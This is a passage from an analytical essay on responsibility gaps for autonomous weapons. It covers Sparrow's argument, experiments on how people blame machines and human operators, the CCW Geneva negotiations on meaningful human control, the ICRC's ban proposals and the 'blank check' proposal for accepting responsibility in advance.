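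Sparrow explicitly compares the weapons of his day to artillery, so selecting a target by a fixed description cannot be enough to make a weapon autonomous in his sense. Unpredictability is not enough either, since shells are unpredictable too. He more fully describes a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs, desires and values, and revises them as it learns. The Captor mine had none of these capacities, and its officers decided where and when to lay it and could keep it away from shipping lanes.

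A more recent candidate is the Kargu-2, a drone that, according to a United Nations panel of experts on Libya, may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers without a data connection to its operator. Operating without a connection does not show that a drone has ends of its own, although the case sounds like Sparrow's. Lauwaert and Oimann say it is unclear to what extent fully autonomous weapons exist.

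Militaries can also choose how much of a machine's ability to use. The American navy's Aegis system can detect, select and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, but the navy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence at close range, where a human has no time to decide and an incoming missile is hard to confuse with an airliner. At longer distances the system recommends targets and a person decides. Schieman compares this policy to the way the law treats teenagers, who may drive and work before they may vote. He thinks commanders should let a machine do less than it can, particularly when its apparent intelligence makes its moral limits hard to see.

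Language models fit Sparrow's description better than any of these weapons, since they can at least state aims and give reasons, but Keshet denies that the aims are their own. None of the weapons described here clearly belongs in the middle range, so by Sparrow's own standard his argument gives no reason to withdraw them and applies only to machines that an army might build later.

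## Experiments on whether people hold only humans responsible

Sparrow wrote that people "typically baulk" at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. Defenders of the principle of human responsibility also often present it as common sense that needs little argument. Researchers can test whether people share this view by asking them.

In general terms, most people want a human in charge. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted by the polling firm Ipsos in January 2026. Respondents rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the statement that a machine should never decide whether someone lives or dies unless a human has control over it. The average answer was 6.05 in the United States, 6.12 in Finland, 6.14 in Italy and 5.71 in Taiwan.

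The same people then rated an AI-controlled defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. It was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Americans gave it 4.31 and Taiwanese respondents 5.06. Anyone who took the word "never" literally should have answered 1 or close to it. Some respondents may have pictured the enemy units as unmanned drones, and about a fifth of the Americans gave the system no rating. Even so, many people seem to hold the principle as a strong preference that military need can outweigh. Agreement with the principle predicted disapproval of the defence system, but respondents' views of AI's benefits to society predicted their rating about four times as strongly.

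*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the public objects to autonomous weapons partly because they make mistakes, and would object less if the weapons improved.

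These surveys concern what armies may do. They leave open whom people would hold responsible once a machine had killed someone.

### Danaher's retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) starts from the psychological claim that people are retributivists, who look for a culprit who deserves punishment when someone harms them. He predicts that as robots spread, they will cause more of the harm that people suffer, and people will still want to punish someone. But a robot is not a fit target for punishment, and if Matthias and Sparrow are right, sometimes no human is either. Danaher calls this mismatch between the desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it the retribution gap.

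A responsibility gap depends only on who deserves blame, whereas a retribution gap also depends on people wanting to punish someone, so it would close if they stopped wanting to. Danaher thinks a retribution gap is much harder to close than the gaps in legal liability that earlier writers discussed. This is plausible because an insurer that did nothing wrong can pay a victim's family but cannot go to prison on someone else's behalf.

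Danaher expects three problems. People may blame someone who doesn't deserve it, and a manufacturer could exploit this by steering public anger towards the robot. If courts keep refusing to punish anyone, the public may lose trust in the law. Critics of retribution may also use such cases to argue for abandoning it altogether. Danaher considers this last result a danger because he believes retribution is the right basis for punishment, though someone who thinks punishment should only prevent future harm might welcome it.

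### Sparrow's case in three countries

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested Danaher's idea with a version of Sparrow's story about the surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people through online work platforms in the United States, Japan and Germany. They excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers, which left 307 participants: 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans.

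In the story, two countries are at war and General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Each participant read only one version, in which the pilot was either Woods, "an experienced human pilot", or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

Participants rated how wrong the bombing was, from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong). They also rated how causally and how morally responsible the pilot and the general each were for the deaths, from 1 (not responsible at all) to 7 (completely responsible). Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility first so that participants would not use the moral question to say who had caused the deaths.

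The bombing seemed about equally wrong in both versions, but the ratings of moral responsibility differed, as the table shows. Its first two rows give Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The other rows compare the average ratings with the midpoint of the scale, where "near" means the difference was not statistically significant.

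| Moral responsibility | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woods above EMEX2 (*d*) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General who sent EMEX2 above general who sent Woods (*d*) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| EMEX2 | above midpoint | near midpoint | above midpoint |
| General who sent EMEX2 | above midpoint | above midpoint | above midpoint |
| General who sent Woods | near midpoint | above midpoint | near midpoint |

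If participants had believed that only humans can be responsible, they should have rated EMEX2 close to 1. Its average rating was above the midpoint in two countries and not clearly below it in the third. Participants held the machine less responsible than Woods, but they were clearly willing to hold it responsible.

The results were broadly similar across the three countries. The gap between Woods and EMEX2 was nearly twice as large in Germany as in the United States, but this difference was not statistically significant and could easily be chance, since roughly fifty people read each version in each country. Unlike the other participants, those in Japan held the general responsible even when he had sent a human pilot. Kneer and Christen point out that all three countries are rich, educated and democratic, so the agreement may not extend to other countries.

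The general's ratings support Himmelreich's argument that a commander answers for the risk of sending an autonomous weapon. Participants held the general more responsible for sending the machine than for sending Woods. They still held him less responsible than Woods, the human pilot, so no human in the machine version was judged as responsible as Woods was. The general's own rating rose when he sent the machine, so Kneer and Christen's remark that people partly excuse commanders who work with machines is true only in comparison with Woods.

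Kneer and Christen also cite a 2022 study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl as consistent with their results. In that study, superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person, which seems to suggest the opposite. One difference is that the earlier study concerned punishment, and people may hold someone responsible without wanting to punish him.

That possibility also matters for Danaher's prediction. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, the result was about the same in both versions and well above the midpoint. Participants apparently wanted to assign a certain amount of responsibility and gave the general some of what they withheld from the machine. Kneer and Christen (2023), an earlier draft, adds that the experiment would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized drop in the average but could have missed a small one. The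 published paper concludes that Danaher's hypothesis about the desire to blame "seems to be empirically valid".

This goes a little too far. None of the questions mentioned punishment, and a participant could give the general a 6 without wishing him any suffering. According to a note in the draft itself, the evidence for innate retributivism is mixed, and many psychologists think people punish for social purposes. The experiment also cannot show that there was a retribution gap, which exists only if nobody deserves the blame. If Himmelreich is right, the general may have deserved some of it.

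### Why people blame machines

Describing EMEX2 as making its own decisions may have encouraged participants to blame it. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) looked at how much such wording matters. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents, such as one in which a metal rod impales the shoulder of a factory worker repairing a conveyor belt. The equipment that moved the rod was "an autonomous fabrication robot" half the time and "a fabrication machine" the other half, and nothing else in the account changed.

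In the first study, 145 people each read eight of these accounts. They blamed the robots more than the machines, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and also credited them with more agency, such as self-control. A second study with 143 people gave a similar result. In a third, people blamed a military robot more for a civilian's death when the robot was more sophisticated. The differences are modest, and one of the three questions about blame was only about whether the robot had caused the accident. But the label alone produced the effect, without any description of what the robot had decided.

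The second study also asked whether the robots and machines could feel emotions. People gave both about the same low rating, and those who credited robots with more feeling did not blame them significantly more. Whether or not Sparrow is right that nothing can be responsible unless it can suffer, people don't seem to require this before they blame a machine. Their blame depends more on whether it appears to plan and choose. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) reports Minjoo Joo's finding that people assigned more blame to AI systems that they saw as having human-like minds. Joo worries that companies could use such systems as scapegoats.

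People do not always judge machines more leniently than humans. Dawtry and Callan mention experiments in which people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. Either choice is defensible in those dilemmas, and people may expect a robot to save the most lives. Bombing prisoners is a crime whoever does it, and perhaps people judge it most harshly when the perpetrator could have had a human motive.

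### Which humans take the blame

Participants in Kneer and Christen's study held a general more responsible when he used a machine. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found the opposite for drone operators. They ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, using scenarios in which a mistake killed civilians. Respondents blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous. They also trusted the operator less, although their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

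The difference probably lies in the two people's jobs. The general chose which pilot to send, regardless of how the aircraft worked. The operator's task was to control the drone, so a more autonomous drone left the operator less to do and less to get wrong. If this is right, automation shifts blame from the person whose work the machine takes over to whoever decided to use the machine.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this more directly by asking about several people at once. In its first experiment, 260 people read about Astra, an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. Astra wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. The story mentions a nurse who operates the system, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. In its three versions, the nurse is either "in the loop" and must authorise each decision, "on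 the loop" and steps in only when necessary, or "out of the loop" because the staff no longer control the system once it is running.

Participants rated the nurse's responsibility almost the same whether she had to approve the decision or only watch over the system, a distinction to which lawyers and regulators attach great importance. Taking her out of the loop had a very large effect on her rating (*d* above 1.39) and a medium to large effect on the ratings of the IT staff and the board (*d* above 0.73). This suggests that blame moved from the nurse to the people who had built and bought the system. The decline that Zwald and colleagues found may therefore come mostly at the last step, when the operator can no longer intervene.

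Astra's own rating stayed the same throughout. This is a little surprising, because *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found in its third study that the more people blamed either the human or the machine, the less they blamed the other. The paper's three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently and either broke a norm or kept to it. People blamed whichever had broken the norm, and they blamed humans and machines equally for doing so.

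The number of parties that participants could blame may explain the discrepancy. Meier and colleagues' participants had only two, so any blame they took off one had to go to the other. In the hospital scenario, participants could shift blame to the IT staff or the board. Astra also made the same mistake in every version, so if people assign blame for breaking norms, there was no reason for its share to change.

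Meier and colleagues' finding that participants treated humans and machines equally is harder to reconcile with the leniency shown toward EMEX2. The relationship between the two parties may matter, since the human and machine in their study worked side by side, while EMEX2 had a general above it who could take part of the blame.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports similar evidence from a study of almost 5,000 people, who judged cars that share the driving with a human. When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. People may expect the human to catch the machine's errors more than they expect the machine to catch the human's.

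A second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, with 520 people, varied how well the hospital had designed the system. The experiment used two requirements for meaningful human control from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and at least one person must understand what it can do, where it fails and what effects it is likely to have. When the system failed these requirements, the ratings of the IT staff and the board changed. The paper calls the effect pronounced, but it accounted for only about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in the answers.

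Participants blamed the nurse just as much whether or not the system met the design requirements. This makes her a good candidate for a "moral crumple zone", a term for the nearest operator who takes the blame when a wider system fails.

### How responsible the overseer feels

In these experiments, people judged characters in a story. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) instead put 274 participants in the operator's position and asked how responsible they felt.

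Each participant watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone. After thirty seconds a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out any actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the first nine videos the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced at least one.

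Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those with more options. They also felt they had contributed less to the outcome and known less about the situation, which matches the control and knowledge conditions quite well. More surprisingly, participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

No participant could have prevented the last crash, yet those with six options felt more responsible than those with one. They may also have been thinking of earlier crashes that a better choice would have avoided, which would weaken the comparison. But the result suggests that having a choice on the screen can make people feel responsible even when the choice makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may add pointless options to make an overseer feel in charge. They reject this because such oversight would be neither effective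 nor morally responsible.

The results also show a conflict between safety and responsibility. Removing some of the bad options did not significantly improve participants' decisions. Only the group with a single option did better than the others, and its members felt least responsible. They could still reject the AI's choice, but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions. An employer who wants few crashes would therefore have a reason to give the overseer no real choice, which would make the need for an overseer unclear.

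These participants felt less responsible, but they did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible. Their ratings of the AI's developer stayed the same. According to the paper's abstract, so did their ratings of the AI, although the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Unlike Meier and colleagues' participants, these people were judging themselves, and people may be more willing to excuse themselves than to blame others. The crashes were also simulated, which may have made it easier for participants to excuse themselves.

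### Blaming a machine and deserving blame

Kneer and Christen think people are mistaken to blame EMEX2. They suggest that people may wrongly attribute malice or recklessness to the machine, or may talk about its intentions as a convenient way to make sense of what it does, without believing that it has any. Teaching people how such machines work should reduce the first kind of blame but might not affect the second, which involves no false belief. Neither explanation is a reason to think that EMEX2 deserved the blame.

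Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the wish for retribution cannot justify punishing someone when a robot has caused harm and nobody is clearly to blame. He compares the wish to an implicit bias and thinks that people should take responsibility for having it. On this view, people should respond to a retribution gap by working on that wish, and should not punish someone such as a general unless there are independent grounds for blaming him.

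Even philosophers who follow Strawson, and explain being responsible through the practice of holding one another responsible, require the reaction to be fitting, and a large majority can react unfittingly. Survey results might seem to count for more with these philosophers, but if most people blamed the nurse for a death she had no means of preventing, a Strawsonian could still say they were wrong.

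The ratings weaken the appeal to common sense. Most people agree that a human should control decisions about life and death, but many of them also hold machines partly responsible for such decisions. The claim that only humans can be responsible therefore needs a supporting argument other than common opinion, such as Sparrow's about suffering or Keshet's about commitment.

These experiments also help anyone who has to predict where blame will fall after an accident. A hospital that stops asking its nurses to approve each decision, and asks them only to watch for errors, should expect the public to blame the nurses about as much as before. It therefore has a reason to check beforehand whether a nurse who is watching can stop a mistake in time.

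## The Geneva talks and human responsibility as a rule for weapons

For more than ten years, diplomats in Geneva have tried to turn the popular wish for a human in charge into a rule for armies. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the treaty as a framework for banning or restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, each about one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. The Convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

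The members agreed in 2016 to set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2019 the group annexed eleven guiding principles to its report. Under one of them, which is close to the principle of human responsibility, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. All the members accepted it, including those developing autonomous weapons.

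### What the 2019 principle rules out

Under the principle, an officer cannot escape blame for a massacre by pointing out that the weapon picked the targets, and no court can try the weapon in his place. It is less clear whether the principle forbids any weapons. It could mean that nobody may use a weapon for whose actions no human would be responsible, which is the deployment constraint, or only that people stay responsible whatever weapon they use, which would rule out no weapon.

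The reason given for the 2019 principle is that accountability cannot pass to a machine, but that doesn't settle whether a human keeps it or nobody has it. Sparrow's argument about the surrendering soldiers concerns the case in which nobody has it, which the principle does not provide for.

Later drafts treat the principle more as a reminder. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of 18 December, states and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for "their decisions with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems). The 2019 principle required people to retain responsibility, which they could presumably lose, but this draft treats them as responsible whatever happens.

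The draft also makes people responsible for their decisions about a weapon, but not for what the weapon does afterwards. An officer who launches an autonomous drone must therefore answer for launching it, as Himmelreich's commander does, but nobody has to answer for its choice of victims.

The sentence is easier to satisfy because it covers states as well as individuals. A state can apologise and pay compensation even if no one in its army did anything wrong. Another paragraph requires states to ensure individual accountability, but only in line with their obligations under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

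### Why states draw opposite conclusions from it

In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the sentence about machines. The coalition also told the delegates that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. If that is right, a weapon without such control leaves nobody accountable, and the principle forbids it. By November 2015, nine states had called for an advance ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Human Rights Watch overview quoted in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The Holy See considers it wrong in itself for a machine to control whether a human lives or dies, an objection that would stand even if an officer were fully responsible.

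Most governments that want new law would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that support a treaty in general terms.

The United Kingdom accepts that humans must stay responsible and concludes that no new treaty is needed. It told the UN Secretary-General that there is "no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law) because the law already regulates how states develop, buy and use any weapon. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training tool for British defence staff, quotes this position and supports it with the philosopher Deane Baker's comparison of an autonomous weapon to a dog.

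In the tool's version, someone looks after a neighbour's dog with only a note about its food and favourite toy. If the dog bites a postman, the sitter is accountable, and the neighbour shares accountability if he failed to mention that the dog dislikes postmen. An army likewise holds a handler accountable when a combat dog attacks the wrong person. The army may kill the dog to protect the public, not to punish it. According to the tool, accountability for a dog is therefore never a problem.

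This is right about answerability and often about liability, but not always about blame, as the example of the owner with the broken gate latch showed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government names a responsible officer who lacked these, holding that officer responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in a tribunal. The training tool also includes a question about what project teams will do when accountability is unclear, which implies that it sometimes is.

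The British claim is therefore true in a limited sense. The law of war applies to an autonomous weapon as it does to any other, but the weapon can kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a war crime.

Russia makes a similar claim about existing law. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records the Russian delegate saying he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He called human control an important part of complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. At the same meeting, Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Everyone at the meeting favoured human control, and much of the disagreement was over who should define it.

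These governments disagree about step 3, the claim that no human is responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous machine does. None of them rejects the principle, but it doesn't settle whether that claim is true.

### What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. The group wanted humans, not computers, to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and thus morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase, but nobody had worked out in detail what made control meaningful, so engineers could not design for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to develop a theory of meaningful human control.

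They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on takes part in every attack but has no information for judging any of them. A person with more influence may still misunderstand what the machine can do, or be in no state to react properly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. Roughly, people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own, even if ordinary physical causes explain the whole process. On this view, control isn't a special human power, and delegating a task doesn't automatically end it. Applying the theory to a machine together with the people around it gives the two conditions that the experiment with the hospital system Astra later used.

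One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The other, tracing, is that what the system does must always be traceable to at least one human who took part in designing or operating it. That person must be in a position to understand the system and to see that others may fairly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

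Neither condition mentions a moment when someone approves an attack, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether there has to be one. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it begins, while Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss, thinks that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks can provide enough control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the Geneva talks asked delegates whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects its target.

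### A munition that searches for an hour

Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. Its task is to search a valley for an hour and attack any air-defence radar of a certain type. The officer knows what kind of object it will hit, but not which one, or exactly where and when. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) traces the legal and ethical difficulties of autonomous weapons to this kind of ignorance.

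The officer wants to destroy radars and to spare civilians, the wounded and anyone who surrenders. At launch, these aims don't conflict. Forty minutes later, an ambulance stops beside a radar, or the crew come out with their hands up. An officer who could see this would call off the attack, but a munition that detects only the radar's signal dives anyway, so it fails the tracking condition.

The army could build a munition that recognises ambulances and surrender, though this is difficult. It could also keep the present munition and use it only where neither is likely to occur within the hour, such as an empty stretch of desert. The same munition can therefore satisfy the tracking condition in a desert but fail it in a town. A ten-minute search is also easier to defend than a ten-hour one, because the situation has less time to change.

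Tracing depends on what each person knows. The manufacturer's engineers may know that the sensor confuses the enemy's radar with a model that civilian airports use, but not where the army will send the munition. The officer may know there is an airport in the valley, but not that the sensor makes this mistake. Together they know enough to prevent an accident, but no single person does, so tracing fails. A proper briefing would fix this.

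The conditions do not always fail together. If the officer knows that the munition cannot recognise surrender and sends it against a position where soldiers are already surrendering, tracking fails, but the officer is clearly to blame. So a weapon can be outside meaningful human control without creating a responsibility gap.

Control may not always prevent a responsibility gap. The officer may have understood the munition, chosen a seemingly empty valley, and still killed a shepherd whom nobody had reason to expect there. Investigators can trace the death to the officer, who must answer for it but does not seem to deserve blame. Meaningful human control does not guarantee that someone is to blame for a death. It does make such deaths rarer and gives the family someone to question, which may be all that respect for the dead requires under Sparrow's just-war premise.

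### The text on human judgement and control

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS turns similar ideas into practical measures. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand, and so includes the radar-hunting munition. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists ways in which states should ensure it:

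- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people in charge can adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a human, for example by learning while in use.
- The army can switch it off in time, or the weapon destroys or deactivates itself.
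- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Limits on time and area help with tracking for the reason the munition example illustrates. The restriction on learning targets machines like Matthias's Mars vehicle. Elsewhere the draft calls for training and understandable displays, which help with tracing. These measures might constrain an army quite tightly, but the draft introduces the list with "should", which makes them recommendations.

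According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an earlier draft, dated 8 November 2024, prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. This would have made the principle a real constraint on deployment. By December 2025 the draft no longer included the prohibition, only the list of measures. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban.

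The expert group adopted its final report during the night of 4 September 2026, after a last round of cuts. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises the Washington Post's account of the cuts. American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, pressed for changes in a closed session for about 15 hours. They removed the requirement that weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a duty to take ethical considerations into account, and a provision that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

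Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists other deletions from the talks' report, including all references to design and development, explainability and traceability. The talks' report still requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law. The deletions weaken traceability most. An officer will struggle to understand a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and after a death investigators need to reconstruct what the weapon detected and why it attacked.

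On the last day, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, clarified which weapons the text covers. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that "a specific group of targets" means one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and leave it to find the members, the text covers that weapon. Türkiye, whose arms industry makes the Kargu-2 drone, then stated its understanding that the references to control create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. A state that reads the text this way can endorse all of its provisions on human control without changing its own practice.

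### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, wants rules that depend less on how "control" is defined. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the draft's prohibition on using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The prohibition would rule out sending the loitering munition into a busy valley with a sensor nobody had tested there.

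The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any such weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or that has a target profile representing a person. The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which were one of Sparrow's examples of an unacceptable weapon.

Another addition would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. An army may lawfully attack the bus while troops are aboard, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and impact.

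The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people mainly because of the harm they could cause. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to get hold of them. These reasons would hold even if an officer accepted responsibility for every death, so the objection that a commander is responsible after all weakens the proposal less than it weakens Sparrow's argument.

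The proposal would also let an autonomous munition attack a tank with four soldiers inside, because its target is the tank, though the principle is often thought to forbid such an attack. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 3 December 2026) called again for a ban on anti-personnel systems. The principle in its title, taken literally, would protect the tank crew too. The narrower rule has a practical advantage, since a lawyer can ask what the weapon's sensors are set to look for without first settling who would deserve blame. But a software update may change the answer, so inspectors could not rely on looking at the hardware.

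### The decision of 21 November 2026

The Convention's members hold a review conference every few years, and at the one in November 2026 they had to decide what to do with the experts' report. By Automated Decision Research's count, 70 of the 128 members were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text as it stood before the September cuts. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol. Creutz had warned in May, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), that individual great powers could block any decision.

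In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal grew weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the proposal was for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the conference had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped that mention.

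The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. Its members have not agreed on whether it will be binding or what it should prohibit. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already governs these weapons. Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. In September, China and the United Kingdom had asked for a new mandate that all members could accept, but had not called for a treaty. The conference's Swiss president defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

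The word "elaborate" may matter less than the campaigners fear, since experts who draft an instrument line by line do much the same work as negotiators. The consensus rule matters more because it still lets either Russia or the United States block a binding text in 2028, and after September's cuts there is little reason to expect either to accept strict limits.

### Weapons already in service

Countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without a human (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, September 2026). Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths from such weapons in Ukraine. The talks have not obliged any state to withdraw them. For now the limits come from existing law and from each country's own policy, which its government can change alone. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update, within 90 days, its 2023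 directive on autonomy in weapons, which contained safeguards similar to those cut in Geneva. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

Even a binding version of the December 2025 draft would probably leave most of these weapons in service. It would require states to destroy existing autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, apart from a few kept for training and for developing countermeasures. But each state would review its own weapons, and almost any weapon has some lawful use if the army restricts the place and time enough. Armies would keep the loitering munition but might have to stop sending it into towns. That change could save many lives, but it would come from the limits on area, duration and targets. The principle of human responsibility alone would not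 require it, because the principle requires only that someone be responsible, and a government can say that its officers are.

The draft does not cover some of the most consequential military software. Its description of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that only propose targets, because they do not carry out the attack. According to a Washington Post report cited by NV, American forces used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The deleted requirement to verify AI-identified targets addressed this kind of use more directly than any of the remaining provisions on human responsibility.

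The principle is more useful after a weapon has killed the wrong people. The December draft would require states to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, and to take appropriate action, however long the weapon has been in service. The principle also rules out the excuse that the machine decided. But an investigation needs evidence of what the machine did, and the September report no longer mentions traceability or explainability. Without them, an officer who accepts that he has to explain an attack may be unable to find out why it happened.

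## The proposal that someone accept responsibility in advance

Sparrow concluded that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons because no human could justly bear responsibility for what the weapons did. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept his premise and his reasons for not blaming the programmers or an unfeeling machine. But they think he overlooked the possibility that a person could agree, before anyone switches the machine on, to take responsibility for whatever it does.

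Champagne and Tonkens call this agreement a "blank check" because it identifies the responsible person before anyone knows how much that person will have to answer for. They claim only that if an army does use autonomous weapons, a willing person can ensure that a human is responsible. They do not recommend using such weapons.

### How a signature could make someone responsible

In the military version, the signer is someone of high rank, such as a president or a general, who knows that the machines make their own decisions. To hold the office, the signer must accept the blame for what the machines do in war. In return, the signer gets the prestige of the office, and also the praise if a machine behaves admirably. Consent must be informed and free. If a superior forces an officer to sign, the officer is not responsible, and the superior arguably is. Soldiers further down the chain of command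 could state in writing whether they are willing to use the machines, and so whether they accept part of the responsibility.

A person who signs a "blank check" accepting responsibility in advance does not need a causal link to a particular killing to be responsible for it. Champagne and Tonkens compare the signer's link to the killing with the link between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists because people agreed on it. Scapegoating also links a person to a harm by decision alone, but the signer has consented. Sparrow objects that holding the commanding officer responsible would be unfair. Champagne and Tonkens reply that it is unfair for others to assign her the responsibility, but not for her to assign it to herself.

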